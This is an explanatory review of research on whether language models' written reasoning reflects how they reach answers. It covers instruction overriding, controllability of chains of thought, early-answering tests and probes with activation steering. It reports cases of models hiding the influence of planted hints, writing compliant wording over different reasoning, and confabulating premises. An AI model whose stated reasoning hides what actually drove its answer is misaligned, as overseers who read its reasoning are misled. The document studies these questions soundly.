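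The perception test works best on the puzzles, where the correct solution often begins by restating the altered condition ("all coins are actually identical"). A model whose reasoning resembles that step has probably acknowledged the condition. In the maths problems, a matching step could be a piece of algebra, which is weak evidence that the model took in the new condition. The results for o3-mini and o4-mini are also hard to use, because OpenAI doesn't release those models' full reasoning.

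Even on the puzzles, the test can't distinguish a model that misreads the wording from one that reads it correctly but doesn't act on it. The model that changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile" may well have passed, and so may one that accepted "permanently" and then failed to apply it. Telling these cases apart requires reading the reasoning.

Jang and colleagues have some evidence about when models drop the condition. They compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy barely fell until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, so a model can start toward the familiar solution and still reach the right answer. In reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the text went on. This suggests that models drift toward the familiar solution gradually, although a model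 that had settled on it from the start might write the same way.

### Reasoning and ordinary instructions

The same thing can happen with instructions unrelated to famous puzzles. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Asking models to reason first lowered their compliance in 13 of 14 cases. Llama-3-8B's compliance fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Stronger models lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2%, and DeepSeek V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%.

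Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning helped models follow formatting instructions and unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on planning the content and neglected a simple rule. It also led models to add seemingly helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a response that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

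They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more or less weight to earlier parts of the text as it writes. Models gave less attention to the words of the rule when answering after reasoning than when answering directly. This is consistent with a model identifying the rule early on and the rule's influence fading by the time it answers. But attention weights at each step add up to one, and reasoning adds much more text to spread them over, so some of the drop would happen even if the rule mattered just as much.

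### Programs that solve the old problem

A model that gets an altered problem wrong may have given the old answer, or it may have tried to follow the new condition and made a mistake. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) checked for the old answer. They changed the wording of 50 exercises from the programming site LeetCode and ran the models' programs against the original tests, where passing meant that a program had solved the old problem.

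In one type of edit, Ismailov and Asanova swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", and made up to ten such swaps in a row. Afterward, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. They count the other 54% as having reacted to the change. That count is generous, because a program that fails the old tests may just be broken, and the models already failed 8 to 15% of the exercises before any edit. Reasoning versions of the models reacted no more often than the ordinary ones.

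In these runs, the function the model had to write kept its original name, which often describes the task. A name like "maxSum" suggests that "min" is the mistake. Replacing the name with a neutral word lowered the share of programs that passed the old tests to 34%. So some of the apparent overriding was probably a choice between two conflicting parts of the prompt, which is close to what Jang and colleagues call input distrust. The function's name can't explain the remaining 34%.

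Ismailov and Asanova also found a pattern that looks just like the operator's puzzle. They compared the explanation accompanying each program with the model's explanation for the unedited exercise. More than half of the explanations that had changed a lot came with programs that still passed the original tests. They conclude that the models write explanations as if the task had changed but reuse the old algorithm.

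Their worked example doesn't support this very well. The exercise asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The researchers replaced "characters" with increasingly obscure terms, ending with "phonemes" (units of sound) and "morphemes" (units of meaning). One reasoning model wrote "characters (morphemes)" in its explanation, and all six models still split the string at the spaces. But a run of morphemes between two spaces is still one run, so the count is the same and the old program is still correct. Much of the change in the explanations also appeared as soon as the researchers replaced the function's name, before they added any jargon. The swapped words are much better evidence of a real failure, because turning "max" into "min" usually changes what the program should do.

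### Told to use the wrong kind of inference

An instruction can also tell a model how to reason without specifying the answer. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to use one of three kinds of inference. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from the premises, induction works out a general rule from examples, and abduction looks for the most likely explanation. Each question suited one kind, but the researchers tried all three instructions, so about two thirds of the instructions didn't suit the question. A separate model then judged which kind of inference the reasoning used.

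Models ignored the instruction and used the suitable kind of inference in 43.5% of all responses, followed an unsuitable instruction in 18.6%, and did neither in 5.7%. In the rest, the instruction suited the question and the model followed it. When the instruction and the question conflicted, models complied about 28% of the time.

Answers were generally more accurate when the reasoning suited the question. On FOLIO, a set of deductive logic problems, responses with suitable reasoning were 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those in which the model followed an unsuitable instruction. On a set of real-world claims to fact-check, the difference was below 20 points. These figures don't measure how much the instruction reduced accuracy, because the models' behaviour determined which group each response fell into. A model might be more likely to follow an odd instruction on a question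 it can't solve anyway.

Gemini 3 Flash was about equally accurate whichever kind of inference it used, except on FOLIO. Tan and colleagues suggest that its reasoning may be mostly post-hoc. That is possible, but accuracy could also stay similar because some questions can be solved in more than one way. For example, a model could choose the more likely of two stories by weighing explanations or by applying a general rule about how people behave.

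In one published piece of reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B fails to follow an instruction to use abduction. The FOLIO problem is whether Montana is home to the city of Missoula, and one of the premises states that it is.

| What the model writes | What happens to the instruction |
|---|---|
| It will "apply abductive reasoning" to find the "most probable and simplest hypothesis" | The model notices the instruction and repeats its wording |
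| Premise 2 lists Missoula among Montana's cities, which supports the conclusion | The model drops the instruction, because it reads the conclusion straight off a premise |
| The other premises add context or concern other places, and none contradicts the conclusion | The model checks for contradictions but compares no rival explanations |
| The conclusion is "supported directly by premise 2" | The final answer depends on deduction alone |

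The printed version omits a passage between the first and second rows, so the model may have switched earlier than it appears to in the table. The text doesn't establish Tan and colleagues' claim that the model knows abduction is inappropriate and chooses to hide its real reasoning behind compliant wording. A model that automatically copied the prompt's vocabulary and then solved the problem in the obvious way would produce the same four steps.

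Ignoring the instruction did no harm here, because the conclusion follows from the premise. An operator who compared the outputs with and without the instruction would see that it added language about hypotheses but left the answer unchanged. The operator would be wrong to conclude from this that the answer was faulty.

Tan and colleagues also looked for signs that models register an instruction they don't follow. They trained probes on the open models' activations, and the probes could identify which kind of inference the prompt had asked for. The models therefore probably didn't miss the instruction. But the prompt names the kind of inference, so a probe could succeed by picking up traces of the word even if the model hadn't understood the instruction.

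### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Some instructions apply only to the chain of thought, such as "reason in French" or "use no commas while reasoning". The answer should stay the same, and the reasoning shows whether the model complied. This makes it easier to detect when a model understands an instruction but fails to act on it.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 maths, science and common-sense questions paired with six types of instruction. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time when the instruction applied to the final response, but 15.6% of the time when the same kind of instruction applied to the reasoning. The best model, Qwen3-235B, complied 25.0% of the time in its reasoning and 78.7% of the time in its responses.

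Compliance varied widely between instructions, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but none of the six models ever reasoned entirely in capital letters or wrapped its reasoning in JSON, a structured data format. All six can write in capital letters, and they followed both of these instructions more often when the instructions applied to the response.

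In one example, the prompt instructed DeepSeek-R1 to use fewer than five words when reasoning about 10 + 5. The model plainly understood the instruction, because it began by writing that the user wanted it to reason in under five words, but that sentence alone broke the limit. It then gave the correct answer, 15.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports similar results from a larger test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines an existing benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Compliance tended to fall as models reasoned for longer. In one small model, further reinforcement learning on maths reduced compliance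 more than tenfold.

OpenAI found that models' reasoning often includes an acknowledgement that it is breaking the instruction, and then continues to break it. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens. In those cases we can rule out both not noticing and misreading, because the reasoning could hardly include a remark about failing to use lowercase letters if the model had not understood what the instruction requires.

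A later example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September. The prompt contained a physics question and an instruction to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters in the reasoning without mentioning the instruction. GPT-5.5 began by restating the instruction, which it had been told not to mention, and called it "weird". It wrote "Need comply" and considered keeping the analysis short or leaving it out, but then worked through the physics in normal capitalization and chose the correct option.

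A gap between what a model writes that it should do and what it does isn't, on its own, a sign that it chose its answer in advance. GPT-5.5 wrote that it needed to comply with an instruction about letter case and then didn't, even though no verdict depended on it. So when the expenses model writes that a missing receipt counts against a claim and then approves the claim, it may not have settled on approval in advance.

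Newer models follow these instructions much more often. Because longer reasoning is harder to control, OpenAI compared models on reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Compliance improved for all eight types of instruction. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%, though compliance fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

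The low rates in the earlier studies therefore no longer describe the strongest models, at least when they reason briefly. This doesn't establish whether the same models have also stopped overriding conditions like the infertile rabbits, because writing in alternating capitals takes control over style, while the rabbit puzzle requires a model to give up a familiar solution. The results from Jang and colleagues also come from models from 2025 or earlier.

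Astra's improvement also produced a case in which an edit changed all of the reasoning but not the answer. The task was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", with an instruction to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed who it might be anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the correct name. Nothing in that description could have helped it identify the official, but recalling a name takes little working, so Astra could have answered straight from the question.

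## Early answering: asking for the answer before the reasoning is finished

If Astra didn't need its reasoning to name the official, it should have been able to name him before it wrote any. Early answering tests such claims by cutting a model's reasoning short, asking for its answer, and comparing that answer with the one it gives after reasoning in full.

### The procedure

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the reasoning after every sentence. Applied to the taxi claim, their procedure would run like this:

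1. Run the model as usual, and save its whole chain of thought and its verdict.
2. Give the model the same prompt again, followed by its own reasoning up to a chosen sentence.
3. Add the marker that the model normally writes when it has finished reasoning.
4. Add the opening words of an answer, such as "The verdict is", so that the next word has to be the verdict.
5. Record the verdict.
6. Repeat for every sentence, and once with no reasoning at all.

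The opening words in step 4 matter because some models keep reasoning after being instructed to stop. When *OS-Pruner* (2026) left these words out and cut the reasoning very early, several models continued reasoning where the answer should have been, but GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave only the answer.

An experimenter can also record answer probabilities at step 5 to detect shifts that don't change the top answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) records the probability of each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. It compares these forced answers with the results from probes and from a second model that reads the text.

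### The answer trajectory

The procedure produces a series of answers, A₀ to Aₙ. A₀ is the answer with no reasoning, and Aₙ is the answer after all n sentences. Suppose a multiple-choice question gives this trajectory:

C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D

Datta and colleagues define the last switch index, t*, as the largest i for which Aᵢ differs from Aᵢ₊₁. Here A₄ is C and A₅ is D, so t* is 4, and the answer is final from the fifth sentence on. If the answer never changes, they set t* to −1. They then count the tokens the model writes after the answer becomes final.

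The single B is a transient flip, meaning that the answer changes briefly and then changes back. Datta and colleagues count a flip as transient if it lasts at most three sentences. They found two or three transient flips per trace on many multiple-choice and numeric questions, and they treat them as noise.

"Hold-for-k" smoothing removes the noise by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. With k = 3, the B in the example disappears and the trajectory has one switch, from C to D. The rule uses only past answers, so it can run while the model is still writing, but it accepts D two sentences late. If a model first reaches D in its last two sentences, the smoothed trajectory never reaches D, and the trace counts as one where the answer didn't change. This is a drawback for calculations, where the result often comes in the last line.

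### Where the method comes from

Lanham and colleagues introduced early answering as one of four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. The reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

For each cut, they measured how often the early answer matched the final one. They plotted this rate against the share of the reasoning the model was given, and took the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means every early answer matched. Higher scores mean the answer depended on more of the reasoning.

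In another test, they had a model add a mistake to one sentence of the reasoning, and let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The table gives scores for both tests, with the model's accuracy in percent.

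| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
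| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions and on fewer than 10% of the questions in each of the three science sets. The model already got most of the science questions right without reasoning, so there were few wrong answers to correct.

A high score doesn't mean that the reasoning helped, though. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

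Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to check whether reasoning could help for reasons other than its content. They had a model paraphrase the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried hidden information, and accuracy barely changed. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model just needed more computation, but the dots didn't help.

### What later work has changed

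The result about dots no longer holds for all models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer competition maths problems with no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. Nonsense Latin worked just as well. The effect varies a lot between models. On a set of arithmetic problems, filler didn't measurably help GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3, and it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

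DeepSeek V3 can use filler on other tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested it and another open model, Kimi K2, on recalling facts, combining numbers and manipulating strings. Copying the models' stored activations at the filler positions from one problem to another swapped the answers, so the models were doing some of the computation at those positions.

This complicates early answering, because cutting the reasoning short removes both its content and the computation the model could do with more tokens. A model that answers wrongly when stopped early may have needed the information in the missing sentences, or only the extra computation. An experimenter could check by replacing the missing sentences with filler of the same length.

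Later work has also questioned Lanham and colleagues' conclusion about model size. They found that on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, and took this to mean that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. On addition problems, answers with and without reasoning matched more often when the model was larger and when the sum was easier. But a model that can add two numbers without writing anything down will give the same answer with or without working, so the match shows that the working was unnecessary, not that it was false.

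In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size experiment on open models. They point out that weak models often favour one answer letter. A model that answers "A" to every question gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so its answer appears to have been determined before the reasoning.

To correct for this, they shuffled the options, measured how often the model picked the same letter again, and divided the original score by that rate. The smallest models' shares of matching answers then looked much less striking, but in the Llama 2 family, larger models still matched more often than smaller ones.

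The corrected score was strongly correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74, against 0.03 before the correction), which led Bentham and colleagues to doubt that it measures faithfulness. Some of that correlation probably comes from how the correction is calculated. With four options, a model that chooses by content will pick the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its score by about four, while leaving the score of a model that always says "A" unchanged. Even so, their warning seems to apply to the uncorrected measure too, because when the answer is the same before and after the reasoning, the question was often just easy.

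### Measuring the drop in probability

Matching answers is a crude measure, because it ignores smaller shifts in probability. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use a finer one called truncation faithfulness. They take the final answer, a, and measure how much its log-probability falls when they remove step i and everything after it:

sᵢ = log P(a | question, all steps) − log P(a | question, steps before i)

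A version of Qwen3-8B trained only for accuracy scored 3.47 on school arithmetic and 0.15 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that the answer became about 32 times less likely on arithmetic and about 1.2 times less likely on StrategyQA.

Some of that gap may come from the number of possible answers rather than from how much the model relied on its reasoning. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer before reasoning and is certain of it afterwards. On a yes-or-no question, the answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 1, which scores 0.69. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, the probability rises from 0.01 to 1, which scores 4.6. The taxi claim has two possible verdicts, so its score could be small even if the model relied entirely on its reasoning.

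Swaroop and colleagues then trained models to depend more on their reasoning, which raised Qwen3-8B's scores to 4.66 and 0.35. One of their examples makes me doubt that this is always an improvement. The question explains that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and that funerals are sombre, then asks whether playing it at a funeral would be unusual. Replacing any step of the original model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact did not change the probability of its answer. After training, the same kind of replacement made the correct answer about 20 times less likely. The question still contained everything needed to answer it, so it is sensible for a model to keep the right answer here.

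### How early the answer settles

Datta and colleagues applied the method to longer reasoning, mainly from Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages cover four very different tasks.

| Task | Answer never changed (Qwen3-4B) | The same, after smoothing | Tokens after last switch, smoothed | Answer never changed (GPT-OSS-20B, high effort) |
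|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 867 | 56.1% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 1,193 | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 107 | 74.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 856 | 87.3% |

When asked to choose a tool, meaning one program from a list to handle a user's request, Qwen3-4B almost always kept its first choice, probably because matching a request to a tool takes little reasoning. But its answer changed at least once in about four out of five numeric problems.

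The 32% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The average of the unsmoothed figures, weighted by each task's number of traces, is 37%. It rises to 51% without the tool task.

The 760-token figure should also be read with caution. It seems to leave out traces where the answer never changed, since all of the reasoning in those traces would count as coming after the answer. It is also close to the unweighted average of the four smoothed figures in the table. If it was calculated that way, about a dozen tool-choice traces count as much as 330 multiple-choice ones.

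The search figures depend on what counts as the same answer. Datta and colleagues treated two queries as equal if their similarity score was at least 0.9. Stopping at random points skipped 91% of the reasoning, yet the resulting queries still had an average similarity of 0.90 to the final ones.

They also tried to avoid generating the unneeded tokens. A probe read the model's activations after each sentence and estimated whether the current answer would be the final one. Using the probe to decide when to stop Qwen3-4B saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, stopping at random saved a similar number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

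Cutting the reasoning further substantially reduced accuracy on numeric problems. The paper's text gives a loss of roughly 4% for 1,000 tokens saved, but its detailed results for the same probe show a loss of 19 points at 1,048 tokens. Removing the reasoning entirely lowered accuracy by 60 points, compared with 15 on multiple choice. So the numeric answers depended heavily on the reasoning, even though the model often kept writing long after it had the answer.

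An early answer can also be stable and wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the answer never changed in 39% of traces, but accuracy was only 5%.

The model's training matters too. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested models on common-sense questions, law-school admission questions and other problems where reasoning often helps little. Ordinary chat models changed their initial answer 25% of the time and reasoning models 24%. Distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's written reasoning, changed theirs 65% of the time. Distilled models' confidence in the final answer often jumped at the last step, where smoothing would miss the jump.

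Lewis-Lim and colleagues warn against treating an unchanged answer as proof of post-hoc reasoning, because the model may have considered alternatives and then returned to its original answer. In QwQ-32B, the probabilities sometimes shifted noticeably even when the answer did not change.

They also planted hints in prompts and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In some distilled models, the reasoning never mentioned the hint but steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer. QwQ-32B's reasoning sometimes openly acknowledged the hint's influence, but the model's confidence was high from the start and hardly changed, so the hint had already taken effect before the reasoning began.

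### The taxi claim under two prompts

Approving a taxi fare is more like choosing a tool than solving a numeric problem, so we should expect the model to reach a verdict early and rarely change it. To find out whether the instruction affected that verdict, the operator has to run early answering on both the original and the edited prompt.

Here are invented results for three models. Each number is the probability of approval if the model has to answer at that point in its reasoning, averaged over many runs. For simplicity, the reasoning in every run has four sentences. Sentence 1 states that the date fits the meeting, sentence 3 that the card statement confirms the payment, and sentence 4 that the claim should be approved. Sentence 2 depends on the prompt. It states that the fare is normal for the distance under the original prompt, and that the missing receipt counts against the claim under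 the edited prompt.

| Cut after | Model 1, original | Model 1, edited | Model 2, original | Model 2, edited | Model 3, original | Model 3, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (A₀) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sentence 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
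| Sentence 4 (A₄) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

All three models favour approval at A₀ and at A₄ under both prompts. An operator who recorded only those verdicts would see no difference between the two prompts.

For model 1, the edit never changes the probability of approval by more than two percentage points, even right after the sentence about receipts. The answer isn't fixed before the reasoning begins, however, because the card statement raises that probability from about 65% to 90%.

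Model 2 looks pre-committed. Its answer is almost certain before it writes anything, and what it writes makes little difference. The instruction has no visible effect either, but an instruction can affect a pre-committed model. If the edited column had started at 0.75 and stayed there until the conclusion, the instruction would have had its effect before the model began to write.

Model 3 gives the best evidence of weighing. The instruction lowers approval from 80% to 60% at the start, the sentence about the receipt changes the forced verdict to rejection, and the card statement changes it back to approval. This matches the written reasoning. Removing the card statement from the file, as the first section suggested, would be a good way to confirm it.

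The table leaves out another possible pattern, in which the edited prompt makes A₀ a rejection and the reasoning then leads the model back to approval. Someone comparing only the finished outputs would not see that the edit had changed the model's initial verdict.

Smoothing would hide what happened in model 3. Its forced verdicts under the edited prompt are approve, approve, reject, approve, approve, and the hold-for-3 rule would remove the rejection as a transient flip. The operator should look at the unsmoothed probabilities and check whether the probability of approval dips at the same sentence in most runs, since random noise would cause dips at different sentences.

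### Why an early answer can mislead

The dip in model 3 may have another cause. Cutting after sentence 2 makes "the missing receipt counts against the claim" the last thing the model reads before its verdict. In the full reasoning, that sentence is followed immediately by a point in favour of approval. The model may never have leaned towards rejection, and may reject only because the experimenter stopped it mid-argument. A forced answer shows what the model would say if it were stopped at that point, which doesn't normally happen.

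Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,276 hard problems and found that it gave between 9 and 32 more correct answers when its reasoning ended on its own than when it was interrupted at the same lengths and forced to answer.

Producing the forced answer also takes some computation. *Reasoning Theater* notes that the model can combine information from all the preceding text while it processes the request for an answer. An approval at A₀ might therefore be a verdict the model had already reached, or one it worked out because the experimenter asked. Probes taken before the reasoning starts don't require asking for an answer, but they have other problems.

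Early answers can also match the final answer by chance. If a model approves 90% of claims regardless of their details, both at A₀ and in its final verdict, and the two verdicts are independent, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Including claims that clearly deserve rejection would help reveal this bias.

Reasoning that doesn't change an answer may still check it. Lorup made Qwen3.5-9B answer every 2,048 tokens and looked for the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On two large sets of problems, 54% and 64% of the reasoning came after that point. Half of all traces reached it within the first 36% of their length. The point is hard to spot in the text because the model usually states its answer much later than it could have given it.

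But Lorup could identify that point only after the model had finished reasoning. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the harder set and 2.4 on the other, because the model often went on to revise an answer that had looked settled. While the model is still writing, an observer can't tell whether a check will find a mistake.

Cox and colleagues argue that a model with limited computing time gains little by rederiving a conclusion it has already reached, so we should expect some post-hoc reasoning. The operator can test whether the later sentences work as a check by adding a discrepancy, such as a card statement for £84 instead of £48. If the model initially favours approval but switches to rejection when it compares the amounts, the check works, even though it doesn't change the answer on an honest claim.

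## Evidence that the answer is set before reasoning begins

A probe can predict a model's answer from its internal activations just before the reasoning starts. Unlike early answering, this doesn't require asking the model to answer early, so the model then reasons and answers as usual.

### How a probe reads an answer

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its values after a given layer are the activations at that layer.

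Cox and colleagues use one of the simplest kinds of probe. They run the model on many yes-or-no questions, record the activations at the last token before the reasoning, and sort the records by the answer the model eventually gave. They then average each group and subtract one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

This difference of means, w, is a direction. Moving along it takes the activations from those typical of "no" towards those typical of "yes". To score a new question, they measure how closely its activations, x, point in that direction. The measure is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

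score = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

If the list held only two numbers, and the activations averaged (3, 1) before approvals and (1, 2) before rejections, then w would be (2, −1). A new claim with activations (2, 0) would score 0.89 and one with (0, 2) would score −0.45, so the probe would rank the first as more likely to be approved.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, or area under the curve, which some papers write as AUROC. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. If three approved claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two rejected ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the probe has five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.95 therefore means that the probe is good at telling in advance which claims will be approved, not that the model is 95%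 sure of its answer.

### Five small models and four yes-or-no tasks

Cox and colleagues tested ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models. They used Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and check a conclusion about the order of three objects. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at that final colon. The researchers shuffled which option was A and which was B so that the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

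They also replaced the reasoning in some correct responses with an ellipsis, and in others with an altered version that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
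| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | +9 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +10 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On two of the tasks, the probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly before the model had written a word. It did much worse on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues suggest that models work out those answers during the reasoning, and that this is why reasoning improves their accuracy on that task.

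That explanation fits the averages better than it fits the individual models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, 24 points, and had the highest AUC on that task. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. Removing the reasoning also changed hardly any of the smaller models' logic answers, even though the probe predicted them poorly. So a low AUC doesn't show that the answer depended on the reasoning. The model may compute the answer only as it gives it, which is too late for a probe at the colon to detect.

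A high AUC is not enough to show that the answer is fixed before reasoning begins. In the anachronism results, the probe's AUC was nearly perfect, yet wrong reasoning changed at least half of each model's answers.

### Pushing the model along the probe's direction

A probe might predict the answer from something that plays no part in producing it. To test this, Cox and colleagues used activation steering, adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt:

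new xₜ = xₜ + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". In the two-number example, adding w once to (0, 2) gives (2, 1), and the score rises from −0.45 to 0.60. The researchers chose questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer, with α between −20 and 20.

Any large enough push might disrupt a model so much that it guesses, and guessing between two options would change about half of its answers. The researchers therefore added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w as a baseline. These also changed answers, but the share changed levelled off at about 50%. Pushing along w changed more answers in every combination of model and task. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly because random pushes affected them less.

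The reasoning that models wrote before a wrong answer took two main forms. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the answer. Pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, another model repeated this in its reasoning but then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible.

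Many of the steered responses were also incoherent. GPT-5-mini classified the responses, and Cox and colleagues had it classify a random 200 of them twice to check its consistency. In the first pass, it found invented premises alone in 47 responses, a conclusion that didn't follow in 40, and both faults in 108. The two passes agreed on 81.5% of the labels.

Those counts matter for the paper's first alternative explanation, that steering just breaks the model's reasoning. Its counterargument is that random pushes have less effect, and that confabulated reasoning fits the wrong answer too well to come from a broken model. I find that convincing for the confabulated cases, but more than half of the sampled responses were both false and illogical. Such responses became more common as the push got stronger, so the weaker pushes give better evidence.

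Another possible explanation is that steering changes the text the model writes, which then changes the answer. Cox and colleagues point to the non-entailment cases, where the text stayed largely correct but the answer still changed. However, steering was still on while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have changed that answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest a future test that switches steering off before the answer. The invented premises are what we would expect if steering did work through the text. The experiment shows that steering along this direction can change the answer, but not that the model's state at the colon determines the answer without steering.

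The direction may not represent an answer. When the researchers translated w into the words it makes more likely, they got terms such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social acceptability, along with a lot of gibberish. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts that determine the answer in context. In the expenses model, the equivalent concept might be "suspicious". That would be as much a reason for the verdict as the verdict itself, and a line about missing receipts could well affect it.

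Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe did considerably worse than on the chat models on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9. Steering changed only slightly more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models arrive at most answers during the chain of thought and depend more on what they have written.

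### Deciding whether to call a tool

Results from other reasoning models look quite different. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In each item, the model gets a user's request and usually some tools, and either calls a tool or replies in words.

A probe applied just before the reasoning predicted which the model would do with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUROC dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time.

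Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip comes from uncertainty that the thinking introduces. The probe's position could also explain it. A model that is restating the request may encode little about its decision at the current token, but it can still draw on the activations stored at the end of the prompt. The 80% agreement on a two-way choice is consistent with the reasoning having changed a fair number of decisions, though some of the mismatches will be probe errors.

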